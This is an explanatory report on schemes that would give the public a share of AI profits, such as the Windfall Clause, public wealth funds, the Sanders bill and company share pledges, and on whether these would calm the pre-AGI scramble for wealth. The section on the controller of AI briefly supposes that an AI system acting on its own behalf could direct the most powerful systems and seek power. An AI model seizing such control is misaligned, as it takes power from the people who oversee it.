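# Broad-ownership proposals and the personal race before AGI

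## The hurry to secure a place before AGI, and the case for sharing as a cure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at least as well as people. Some people expect its arrival to permanently fix who is rich and who is not, because machines would do the work, their owners would receive the income, and people without capital would have no wages to save from. The personal race is the effort of individuals who fear this to secure wealth, a job or connections before AGI arrives.

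A broad-ownership proposal is any scheme that gives a whole population a claim on AI's profits or on the capital that earns them. Economists, AI companies and politicians have proposed many of these schemes, mostly to limit inequality or replace lost wages. They might also make the personal race before AGI less intense. If everyone will share in the gains, people have less reason to rush to secure a place of their own or to side with whoever ends up directing the most powerful systems.

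### Why AGI might fix who is rich

Economists divide a country's income into the labour share, which workers receive as wages, salaries and benefits, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and other assets. In rich countries the capital share has historically ranged from 20 to 40 percent, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

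Trammell and Patel explain this stability with hammers and hands. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer. As owners accumulate capital, each new machine therefore earns less, while wages rise because each worker has more equipment to use. This corrects the inequality that comes from accumulation. Machines that could also replace workers would end this correction. Owners could keep adding robots that need no workers, and the capital share would climb towards 100 percent.

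Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, express the same idea as an equation, Y = F(K, G(H, AI)). Output (Y) requires both physical capital (K), which includes computers and robots, and thinking, which can come from human work (H) or from AI. As long as some essential tasks still need a person, human work is scarce and keeps a share of income in the long run. Once AI can do every essential task, the human share tends to zero. So does the share of AI software, because it can be copied onto whatever hardware exists. Hardware is then scarce, so its owners collect almost all income, and income becomes as unequal as capital ownership. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* points out that the labour share falls towards zero in every canonical model of automation and growth, provided automation goes far enough.

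That proviso matters because AGI, as usually defined, does *nearly* all valuable work, not all of it. If even a few of the remaining tasks are essential to production, then under the equations of Growiec and colleagues wages keep a lasting share of income, and the frozen world does not come about.

If full automation did arrive, most people would start from a poor position. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If every American held the same mix of assets, full automation would raise the income Gini to around 0.75. It could rise further because poorer households hold much of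 their wealth in their homes, which ordinarily aren't used in automated production. Trammell and Patel use 0.95 as an illustration of where it might settle. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Catching up would also become much harder. Today a person who starts with nothing can save from wages or found a company, but both routes depend on human labour being worth paying for. The rich also tend to save more of their income and earn higher returns, partly because only founders, early staff and large investors can get a stake in fast-growing private firms. Trammell and Patel conclude that without strong redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs. They advise readers who want a share of that future to accumulate capital early, get into private AI firms and take unusual risks.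 This advice is for people who care about their place in the wealth distribution, and it does not follow for someone who only wants enough to live well.

The American labour share fell from 66.2 percent of nonfarm business income in late 1960 to 53.7 percent in early 2026, according to Phillips (2026) in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. Federal Reserve official Barr put it at 52.8 percent for the second quarter, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), and the index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) fell again in the third quarter. The decline is weak evidence for the AGI story, however, because Barr dates its start to 2001, and Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, stresses that the record came before any AI boom in the wider economy.

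Average wages can also rise while labour's share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) offers a proof that further automation can have both effects in a competitive economy, though inequality still grows. The journalist Jasmine Sun acknowledges in her *New York Times* essay *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (2026) that most economists and AI experts do not expect everyone's position to become fixed.

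In a follow-up, jasmi.news' *notes on AI, labor, and China*, Sun considers the main objections: AI may remain a tool that helps workers, cheaper output may raise demand enough that firms need more people, and customers may keep paying extra for human teachers, carers and therapists. Sun sees some merit in each but doubts them all. An image generator that helps a senior designer can replace a junior one, and more demand for software creates no jobs for programmers once AI can write it unaided. On the third objection, Sun describes leaving a therapist who had doubled her hourly rate and talking to a chatbot more instead.

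The dispute is open, but the race does not wait for it to close. People act on what they expect.

### Who is hurrying, and for what

According to Sun, believers in a "permanent underclass" think people have limited time to build wealth before machines replace human labour, after which everyone stays in the class they are in by then. Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old founder, told Sun that this year was a "last chance to be a part of the innovation." Technology workers scramble for lucrative AI jobs even when they have ethical doubts about the work. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, explained that people see "not that many opportunities to make money in the future."

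The Decoder's *AI made a tiny slice of Silicon Valley filthy rich* describes a post in which the investor Deedy Das gives a similar picture. Das roughly estimates that 10,000 founders and employees of AI firms have made fortunes well above $20 million in five years. The people around them ask whether to start a company, whether it is too late to join Anthropic or OpenAI, and which stock will rise tenfold next.

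The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, describes the people worried about securing a place before AGI as "neurotic well-off people in Silicon Valley" who fear missing out on an oligarch's fortune. He thinks that even the losers would be rich. They also have motives besides fear. Qureshi, summarising an interview with Sun, lists the wish to secure one's own future alongside optimism for humanity and a conviction that the technology is coming anyway.

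This testimony all concerns one industry, and much of it comes from one city, so it cannot show how common the motive is. Worry about AI is certainly more widespread. Sun reports polling, presented by the strategist David Shor in February 2026, in which 79 percent of American voters worried that the government had no plan to protect workers. But voters who fear for their jobs are not necessarily racing for a stake in AI. People may also hurry for other reasons. Chinese office workers rush to master AI tools to outdo their peers, according to jasmi.news, in a country where too many graduates were competing for too few desk jobs well before AI.

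### Four ways to share the gains

Under a Windfall Clause, an AI firm binds itself in advance to donate a rising share of any windfall, meaning profits so large that it could earn them only through a transformative advance in AI.

A cash income usually comes from the state. Universal basic income pays everyone regularly and without conditions. It doesn't give them any assets, so it counts as broad ownership only in a loose sense, and only when taxes on AI or capital fund it.

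A public fund, or sovereign wealth fund, is a state-owned pool of investments. The state uses the returns for public spending or pays them to citizens.

Under personal capital, also called universal basic capital, every person holds income-earning assets, such as shares in AI firms, in their own name. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks schemes like this by how much control over capital they give citizens.

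Most advocates justify such schemes by appealing to fairness, job losses or stability. Growiec and colleagues compare the schemes by their effect on inequality, and cite work that presents universal basic capital as insurance against the uncertain course of AI. Trammell and Ho consider people who lose their jobs with little saved, and ask what would ensure continued support for them once their labour is worth little. In 2021, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed taxing land and AI companies' shares, warning that most people would otherwise end up worse off. OpenAI's April 2026 proposal for a public wealth fund, which Sun also describes, is part of a plan to counter the concentration of wealth and power. One researcher who had worked at two leading AI companies told Sun that some colleagues care about inequality because they care about people, while others fear that unrest would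 be bad for business.

Few advocates go on to claim that sharing would change how people behave *before* AGI arrives. That claim needs an argument of its own.

### The argument about the race

The prize gap is the difference between what a person expects to get if they win a contest for position and what they expect to get if they lose. The floor is the living standard they are sure of even if they lose.

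1. People scramble for money, jobs and connections because they expect AGI to open a large and lasting prize gap.
2. A broad-ownership proposal would narrow that gap, by raising the floor, by taking something from the top, or both.
3. People would rely on the proposal when they decide what to do now.
4. No other motive of equal strength would keep them scrambling.
5. So a broad-ownership proposal would weaken the personal race.

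The third premise is that people already believe in the scheme. The race is happening now, but most of the money would come after AGI, so the scheme can calm people today only if they trust it to pay out later. That requires a credible commitment, which is a promise people believe because breaking it would be impossible or would harm whoever broke it. The fourth premise concerns what people want. Someone racing to be safe from poverty may stop once the guaranteed minimum is high enough, but someone racing to get ahead of the neighbours may not.

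The economist Caleb Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, comes close to this argument, with a mathematical model of saving. Households in the model know that AGI may arrive but not when. On its arrival AI takes over all human labour, and each household receives a share of the AI labour that depends on its wealth at that moment:

share of household *i* = (kᵢ / K)^λ ÷ the average of (k / K)^λ across all households

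Here kᵢ is the household's capital, K is the average household's capital, and λ (lambda) sets how strongly a household's AI labour depends on its wealth. At λ = 1, a household that is 10 percent richer gets 10 percent more AI labour. At λ = 0, every household gets the same amount, as if a government had given each one an AI worker to replace its own labour.

When λ is above zero, capital earns its ordinary return and also buys a larger claim on future labour income. Each household therefore saves more to get ahead, but since all of them do it, none gets ahead and all consume less. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma, because each household's best choice leaves all of them worse off. It also raises interest rates, because a household that lends its money gives up the claim on AI labour and wants compensation. At λ = 1, the one-year rate starts at 9.85 or 16.34 percent, depending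 on which of two forecasts of AGI's arrival households believe. At λ = 0, it is about 3 percent under either forecast.

Equal sharing ends the race in the model, but this result has several limits. Raising λ from 1 to 4 adds only one or two percentage points to the one-year rate, so nearly all the effect lies between 0 and 1. Maresca computed nothing in between, so the results cannot show what partial sharing would do. The λ = 0 case also describes a world in which AI never replaces workers. With λ at 1, households begin by saving about 80 percent of output, which Maresca concedes is extreme. The model also assumes premises 3 and 4, since its households know the sharing rule for certain and want only consumption.

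### The argument about the controller of AI

The controller of AI is whoever directs the most powerful AI systems. This could be the head of a firm, an official, a faction, or an AI system acting on its own behalf. The controller might need engineers, officials, investors or voters to go along with a bid for power, and some of them might do so to end up on the winning side.

Some people already argue a mild version of this: staff at AI companies will become a new ruling class and everyone else serfs, so one must get a job there. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* that the main thing these employees have is company stock, and that outsiders can also get exposure to AI firms, if necessary through companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Taking a job at an AI company is very different from helping someone seize power, but the argument for doing so already contains the two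 reasons in the argument below.

1. People back a controller of AI either for a reward or from fear that the controller will shut them out.
2. A secure universal stake would make the reward less tempting, because a person who already has plenty gains less from more.
3. It would also reduce the fear, because people would keep their share of AI's gains whether or not they had backed the winner.
4. So a secure universal stake would leave fewer people willing to side with a controller.

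The effect of sharing ownership depends heavily on whether people's stakes are secure. If the controller pays out the stake or can cancel it, people have one more reason to stay on the controller's good side, and the scheme could add to the hurry to gain a place before AGI.

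## The Windfall Clause: a promise by AI firms to give away extreme profits

Among the schemes for sharing AI's gains, the Windfall Clause depends least on governments, because an AI firm can sign one on its own.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than humans. Shareholders would keep a firm's profits up to a very high ceiling. Bostrom suggested a trillion dollars a year. Everything above that would go to humanity as a whole, in equal shares or by some other universal moral standard. Bostrom thought such a promise would cost a firm almost nothing, because hardly any firm would expect to reach the ceiling.

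Six researchers at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI developed this suggestion into a detailed proposal, first in a short paper, *The Windfall Clause* by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), and then in a full report of the same title by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020). They replaced Bostrom's single ceiling with rates that rise with profits. They define a windfall as annual profits of at least about 1 percent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. They offered the clause for discussion and were not very confident that firms ought to adopt it.

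O'Keefe and colleagues mainly give the usual reasons for the clause, but one passage comes close to the argument about the personal race. They suggest that the clause could do good before it pays out anything, because people who expect a secure future in a world of very profitable AI would worry less about its arrival. They did not test this, and the effect depends on how much each person would get.

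### What a firm would owe

The 2020 report illustrates the clause with four bands. Profits here means income before income tax.

| Annual profits as a share of gross world product | Share of the profits in that band that the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The rates work like income tax brackets, so each applies only to the profits inside its band. A firm that earns more always keeps more, and it never faces a sudden jump in the total it owes. For profits between 1 and 10 percent of world output, the formula is:

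amount owed = 0.009% of gross world product + 20% of the profits above the 1 percent line

The 0.009 percent is what the firm owes on the band below, where the 1 percent rate is close to what a typical large American company already gives to charity. This lower band is mainly for practice. The firm gets used to paying, the recipients set up their procedures while little money is at stake, and the early payments are evidence that the firm meant to be bound. In 2018 Apple's profits were about 0.06 percent of world output, so it would have owed nothing. Only Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, would have reached the 1 percent rate, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history that would have reached the 20 percent rate.

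In the paper's worked example, a firm earns $5 trillion from AI in 2060. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, forecasts that the world economy will produce $268 trillion that year. All sums are in 2010 dollars.

| Band | Profits in the band | Rate | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
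| Total | $5,000 billion | | $488.12 billion |

The firm would give away just under 10 percent of its profits and keep about $4.5 trillion before tax. If ten billion people shared the payment equally, each would receive roughly $49 a year. Output per person in that economy would be $26,800, so each share would equal less than 0.2 percent of output per person.

A sum this small could not change many people's plans. In a very poor household $49 a head would matter, but it comes to 13 cents a day, which nobody could live on. The technology workers who are hurrying to join AI firms or buy their shares would have no reason to stop. The illustrative clause would barely raise the minimum income they could count on, and the firm's owners would lose only about a tenth of their gains, so the prize gap would stay almost the same.

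At the same rates, paying each person $1,000 a year would require a single firm to make about $37 trillion in profit, or 14 percent of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues find it difficult to imagine any firm passing 10 percent. Payments would shrink if several firms divided the market. Five signatories earning $1 trillion each would make the same $5 trillion in total, but none would reach the 20 percent band. Each would owe 1 percent of $732 billion, for a combined $36.6 billion, or less than $4 per person.

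The profits may also go to firms that never signed. If hardware owners end up with nearly all income, as in the model by Growiec and colleagues, a clause that bound only AI developers would not cover chip makers and data centre owners.

Each recipient would get more if fewer people shared the money. O'Keefe and colleagues describe the clause as a possible insurance against becoming unemployable. If one person in ten drew on it, each would get about $490 a year in the example, which is still far below a wage in a rich country. Higher rates would raise more money but make firms less willing to sign, and the proposal relies on them signing voluntarily.

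### Why the promise comes early

Promising to give away future profits costs a firm little while it has little chance of earning them. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a firm that in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of reaching the profits in the example by 2060, and would then owe $488.12 billion a year forever. Because money due decades from now is worth less today, they discount each payment by 10 percent for every year of waiting, which brings the total down to $64.9 billion. Multiplying by the 1 percent chance gives an expected cost of about $649 million.

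For comparison, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, the drug maker Gilead Sciences, gave about $414 million in the same 2010 dollars. Discounting at 10 percent usually means dividing by 1.1 for each year, which would put the expected cost of the clause nearer $1.1 billion. A large technology company could afford the clause at either estimate.

The firm would benefit at once. It could win goodwill from customers and attract researchers who want a responsible employer. O'Keefe and colleagues cite one study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent less in wages than firms with a poor one. Governments might also be slower to tax or seize a company that had already promised to share. Union Minière, a Belgian company that had made huge profits from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb, made a similar offer in 1946. It feared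 criticism and nationalisation, so it offered the colonial government money for social welfare. The governor refused, to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

Signing the clause becomes more expensive for a firm as a windfall becomes more likely. If the chance rose from 1 percent to 20 percent, the expected cost would rise from $649 million to about $13 billion, and the shorter wait for the windfall would raise it further. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore called the project urgent.

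By late 2026 the leading AI companies were growing very fast but were still far from the thresholds. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, which implies profits of roughly $7 billion a year. With a world economy of more than $100 trillion, the illustrative clause would require nothing until profits passed $100 billion. But Anthropic's revenue had grown by 45 percent in three months, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing. Directors of such a company would find it harder than directors in 2019 to dismiss a windfall as a remote possibility.

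### Whether directors may promise the money

Directors have a legal duty to act in their company's interests, so it isn't clear that the law allows them to promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on the law of Delaware, where many large American corporations are incorporated.

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts largely defer to directors' decisions and accept an uncertain or intangible benefit, such as goodwill, as a reason for a donation. The donation must also be reasonable, and for guidance on this the courts look to federal tax law, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10 percent of its taxable income. In the only Delaware case on this point, the parties disputed whether a gift to a museum came to 7 percent of the company's net income or to more than 15 percent. The court approved the gift without deciding which figure was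 correct.

Payments under the clause could go well beyond 10 percent, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare it with stock options, which let a manager buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. In 2005 Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a large block of options. The company had a valuation of only $100 million earlier that year. Zuckerberg used the options in 2012 and 2013 and gained more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been far too much for Facebook to pay him in 2005, but the options had a low expected value when the company granted them, and the law plainly allows such grants.

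Once a firm had signed, its shareholders would struggle to undo the promise. American courts generally enforce promises to charities, and shareholders would normally have only three years from the signing to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues also think a Delaware court would refuse to block payments that an innocent recipient had a contractual right to receive. No court has yet examined this kind of contract, so these are predictions.

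The legal defence depends on a low expected cost, so it also weakens as a windfall becomes more likely. Some AI companies have more legal room to make this promise than an ordinary corporation. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which must pursue a social good as well as profit (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*).

### Taxes and loopholes

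A government could tax the same profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that elected governments often have a better claim to decide how to spend the money and stronger means of collecting it. They defend the clause mainly because they think it would be easier to adopt than a tax. One firm can sign without waiting for a political majority, and a promise made early avoids a later fight with a company rich enough to lobby against any new tax. National taxes would also mostly benefit the country that collects them, while the clause could pay people everywhere. The clause would not prevent taxation, and O'Keefe and colleagues would let a well-designed global tax replace it.

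The international argument is the strongest of these, since Kenyans and Bangladeshis can't vote on American taxes. It is weaker for the people described so far in the personal race, many of whom live in the United States, where tax-funded payments to them could in principle be far more than $49.

A signatory might also try to avoid paying. It could book its profits in a subsidiary or parent company that had not signed, so the contract should bind the parent and count the whole group's profits. It could pay the profits out to shareholders first, but the law allows dividends only from what remains after a company's debts, and a payment due under the clause would be a debt.

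Selling the AI to a firm outside the clause would not help shareholders either, because the sale price would count as profit. Suppose the AI is worth $3 trillion and the clause takes two thirds. Shareholders would end up with $1 trillion if they kept the AI, and with less if they sold it for under $3 trillion, because the clause would also take two thirds of the sale price.

These answers deal with accounting tricks, but they would not stop engineers from leaving a signatory to found a rival that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that other loopholes remain. A company with profits of that size might also be able to bribe officials or defeat any legal challenge. In their 2019 paper, O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause probably cannot by itself deal with a firm that deliberately breaks its word.

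Investors may prefer a competitor that has promised nothing, which would make a company that signed the clause less likely to win. The 2020 report suggests paying in shares instead of cash, so that the firm could still raise money by issuing new shares with a prior claim on the windfall. It leaves open whether this would work, and adds that a clause might not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably created bad incentives.

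### Who would hand out the money

In the 2020 proposal, the firm has a contract with a separate body, the distributor, which receives the money. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch several forms the distributor could take. A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts from different countries to make grants to the projects that most improve human welfare, and its charter would let an outside party sue managers who misused the money. An AI for Good Fund would pay teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals. A Windfall Trust would make every living person an equal beneficiary and could pay a global dividend.

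The choice matters a great deal for the personal race. O'Keefe and colleagues point to estimates that some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar than cash. But someone deciding whether to take a job at an AI company cannot plan around a grant that may go to somebody else, and the trust is the only sketch that gives each person a claim of their own.

The choice of distributor also affects the race between firms. In an ordinary company the profits belong to the shareholders, so a founder who still owns a tenth of the shares has a claim on a tenth of the profits. A hired chief executive usually has a claim on much less. If a clause left the donations to management, the chief executive in the worked example would direct $488 billion a year. The chief executive could not spend that money on personal luxuries, but "the benefit of humanity" is vague enough to cover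 most causes a politically active billionaire might want to fund.

Winning would then be more attractive than it is without a clause, and losing would be worse, which would give the heads of AI companies one more reason to hurry. Today the head of a losing firm may own shares in the winner, perhaps through an index fund. Under this version of the clause, those shares would earn less, and a rival with opposite political views would spend the difference.

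In the 2020 sketches, an independent trust would distribute the money, not the chief executive, which answers the objection. But a firm may draft its own clause differently, and it would help set up the trust. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves suggest that some influence over the spending could persuade firms to sign. A company's board may be a weak check, especially where the founders control most of the votes.

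A better safeguard would be to name the beneficiaries in advance and write the same ones into every firm's contract. The winning chief executive would then not gain a fund to direct, and the losers would know where the money was going. A trust for everyone alive would meet this condition. A game-theoretic model of the clause addresses how much this would slow the firms down.

### What firms and founders have pledged instead

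No AI firm appears to have signed a Windfall Clause as of late 2026. OpenAI once had something similar, a cap on its investors' returns, but no longer does. Companies and their founders have instead pledged shares and personal wealth.

The most detailed commitment comes from Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). In October the company committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Its board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups of people directly. Anthropic gives workers hurt by AI as an example of its concerns. Pollard and Grantham-Philips report that Anthropic puts the total for the "public good", including earlier commitments, at roughly 20 percent of its shares. According to Fortune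 (2026), its seven co-founders have also pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has promised $1 billion as it expands its grant-making. Elon Musk has said that SpaceX, which also develops AI, will give one share "to every kid in America" in 2027, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

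A pledge of shares can be more generous than the illustrative clause. It has no threshold, so it is worth something even if the firm never earns a windfall. If a firm earned $5 trillion, the holder of 20 percent of its shares would have a claim on $1 trillion before tax, about twice what the firm would owe under the clause. A 20 percent stake gives a larger claim than the clause until profits exceed a tenth of world output.

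These pledges make no fixed commitment to anyone in particular. Anthropic's fund is a limited-liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Unlike a charitable foundation, it does not have to give away at least 5 percent of its endowment, and it can disclose less. This structure also lets it pay individuals, which many charities cannot do. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the announcement was closer to an intention to act later than to immediate action.

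Anthropic's fund also lacks the independent trust that answers the chief-executive objection. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, a trust of people with no financial stake generally elects a majority of the company's board. A company that the co-founders organised holds 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust. Anthropic has promised more detail on how it will govern the fund. Unless those details give outsiders control of the fund, the people who run the company will also have a large say in who benefits from it.

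The sums would also be small if everyone shared them. For each trillion dollars that Anthropic is worth, a 5 percent stake comes to $50 billion, or a one-time payment of about $6 for every person alive. The co-founders' personal pledges would do more to narrow the prize gap because they reduce what the winners keep, but a donor who chooses the causes keeps much of the influence that comes with the money. Musk does specify who would receive something. He promises one share to each American child, but nothing to the adults now competing for a place in the industry.

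## Public funds that would hold AI shares for everyone

When an AI company pledges its own shares to the public, it usually keeps a large say in who benefits. A public fund would give that decision to the state.

Norway and Alaska already run funds built on oil money, and the American senator Bernie Sanders cites both as models for AI in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. Those funds were easier to start because, as the policy analyst Tad DeHaven points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, the governments already owned or controlled the oil. No government owns the leading AI companies, so an AI fund first has to acquire shares in them. It then needs rules for voting the shares, turning them into cash and deciding who receives the cash.

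In June 2026 Sanders introduced a bill that covers all of this. OpenAI and the White House have been much vaguer.

### How the Sanders bill would work

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax large AI companies in shares instead of cash. A company with 100 million shares, for example, would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, which would then own half of the total. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would carry half as large a claim on the company.

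The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robots, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. It would therefore cover hardware owners that a Windfall Clause signed only by AI developers would miss.

Several provisions aim to stop companies from avoiding the tax. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to split off its AI operations, and the fund would get half of the separated AI company. The tax would also apply to shares issued later, so a company could not shrink the public's half by issuing stock to its staff. If it paid an engineer with 1,000 new shares, it would owe the fund another 1,000. A company that underpaid would owe shares at a 60 percent rate. A company usually could not escape the tax by moving its legal home abroad if its old shareholders kept control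 or its managers stayed in the United States.

The fund would receive shares of every class in proportion, including any that give founders extra votes. Its half of the shares would therefore carry half of the votes, enough to block a decision but not to force one through. At Anthropic, the co-founders' voting bloc would fall from 50.1 percent to about 25 percent.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast these votes and name as many directors as the fund's shares allow. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even at the expense of the other shareholders, who could not sue them for it.

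Under the bill, the president would choose the commissioners from lists written by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. The two leaders would have to consult the minority party on only five of the seven seats, although Sen. Bernie Sanders's office calls the lists bipartisan in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. If one party held the presidency and both houses, the main check would be a rule that no party may have more than four commissioners. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. They could not own AI shares, or work for an AI company for five years after leaving.

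The payments are less certain than they sound in the announcement. Sanders's office describes an annual dividend of 5 percent of the fund, enough to pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The bill itself only authorises Congress to spend that amount, less running costs, and Congress would still have to pass a separate law to release the money. It could spend the money on cheques, or on health care, education or housing. If it did neither, nobody would have a legal right to $1,000.

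The fund would also need cash to pay out 5 percent of its $7 trillion, or $350 billion, each year. Because it would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends to all their shareholders for the fund to receive that much. They are now spending heavily on growth. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) gives a projection of nearly $600 billion for AI-related investment in the United States in 2026.

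The fund could sell shares instead, which the bill neither requires nor forbids. The LPE Project, which publishes work on law and political economy, argues that regular sales could raise revenue without diluting the fund's influence over the companies. This could be true for a few years, but a fund that sold a twentieth of its holding every year would own only about 30 percent of the companies after ten years. The public would eventually have to choose between larger payments and more shareholder votes.

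### What OpenAI and the White House have discussed

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in a paper on industrial policy in April 2026, two months before the Sanders bill. The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people with no investments. It could hold "diversified, long-term assets" in AI companies and in other firms that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Gardels quotes the passage at length in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*.

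OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "early and exploratory". The passage on the fund doesn't specify its size or how its shares would be voted, and it leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out where the initial money would come from.

To supply such a fund, Altman has suggested elsewhere that companies above a certain size hand over 2.5 percent of their market value in shares each year. If the fund never sold any, it would own about 12 percent of each company after five years, 22 percent after ten, and half after about 27. A gradual levy is easier on investors than a sudden one, but the public stake would still be small if AGI arrived within a few years.

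In early July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the American government 5 percent of the company. According to Tom's Hardware, Altman proposed that every leading American AI developer contribute the same share to a fund modelled on Alaska's. OpenAI's 5 percent was worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. A person familiar with the talks called them "very preliminary", according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and any deal might need an act of Congress.

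President Trump had raised the idea a month earlier. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that he was discussing voluntary stakes and thought he and Sanders were not far apart on some of the economics. Vice President J.D. Vance said Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to giving away cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Pre-distribution means giving people assets at the start instead of redistributing income later. One option was to put AI shares into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. Anthropic stayed out of the talks, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).

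The administration has already taken stakes in other industries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* counts about 30 announced deals. In the largest, the government got 10 percent of the chip maker Intel in exchange for grant money that Congress had already approved. These holdings are not a citizens' fund. Trump signed an order in February 2025 calling for a sovereign wealth fund, but DeHaven notes that no formal fund exists and that an executive order cannot create one.

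By early December 2026, none of these plans appears to have become law or a binding agreement. The Sanders bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it, according to a June article in Fortune (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so Sanders would have to introduce it again. The next Congress may be friendlier because Democrats won both houses in the November midterm elections, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). But Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Trump has spoken only of voluntary stakes, and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, called the Sanders plan "straight up confiscation of property", according to The Next Web (2026).

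As of July, the White House had published no details of its own plan, according to the Congressional Research Service. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants in August to 14 independent projects for research on the company's ideas. No company appears to have handed over the 5 percent.

*Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026) reports that progressives are already considering how they would use government stakes in private companies, with the 2028 election in mind. The existing stakes may not last until then. Intel shareholders are suing to undo the government's holding in the company, according to an August article in Fortune (2026).

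### What each American would receive

The calculations below assume that each fund is divided equally among 340 million people, including children, and pays out 5 percent a year with no running costs.

| What the fund holds | Value of the fund | Per person | Per person each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of every company the Sanders bill covers | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030 |
| 5% of OpenAI and five large technology companies | $800 billion | $2,350 | $118 |
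| Half of OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.53 trillion | $4,490 | $224 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $153 billion | $449 | $22 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |

The $7 trillion figure is a June estimate from Sanders's office. It implies that the AI businesses covered by the bill were worth $14 trillion in total. The $800 billion figure comes from The Fulcrum, which assumes that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta would each match OpenAI's offer.

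The rows for OpenAI and Anthropic use later prices where they exist. Anthropic went public in November, and the Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), valued it at about $1.75 trillion after its shares rose 17 percent on the first day. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put the shares about 45 percent above their offer price by December 4, which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion. The table keeps the March figure for OpenAI, so those rows may be too low. At other valuations, each extra trillion dollars in the fund adds about $2,940 per person, or $147 a year.

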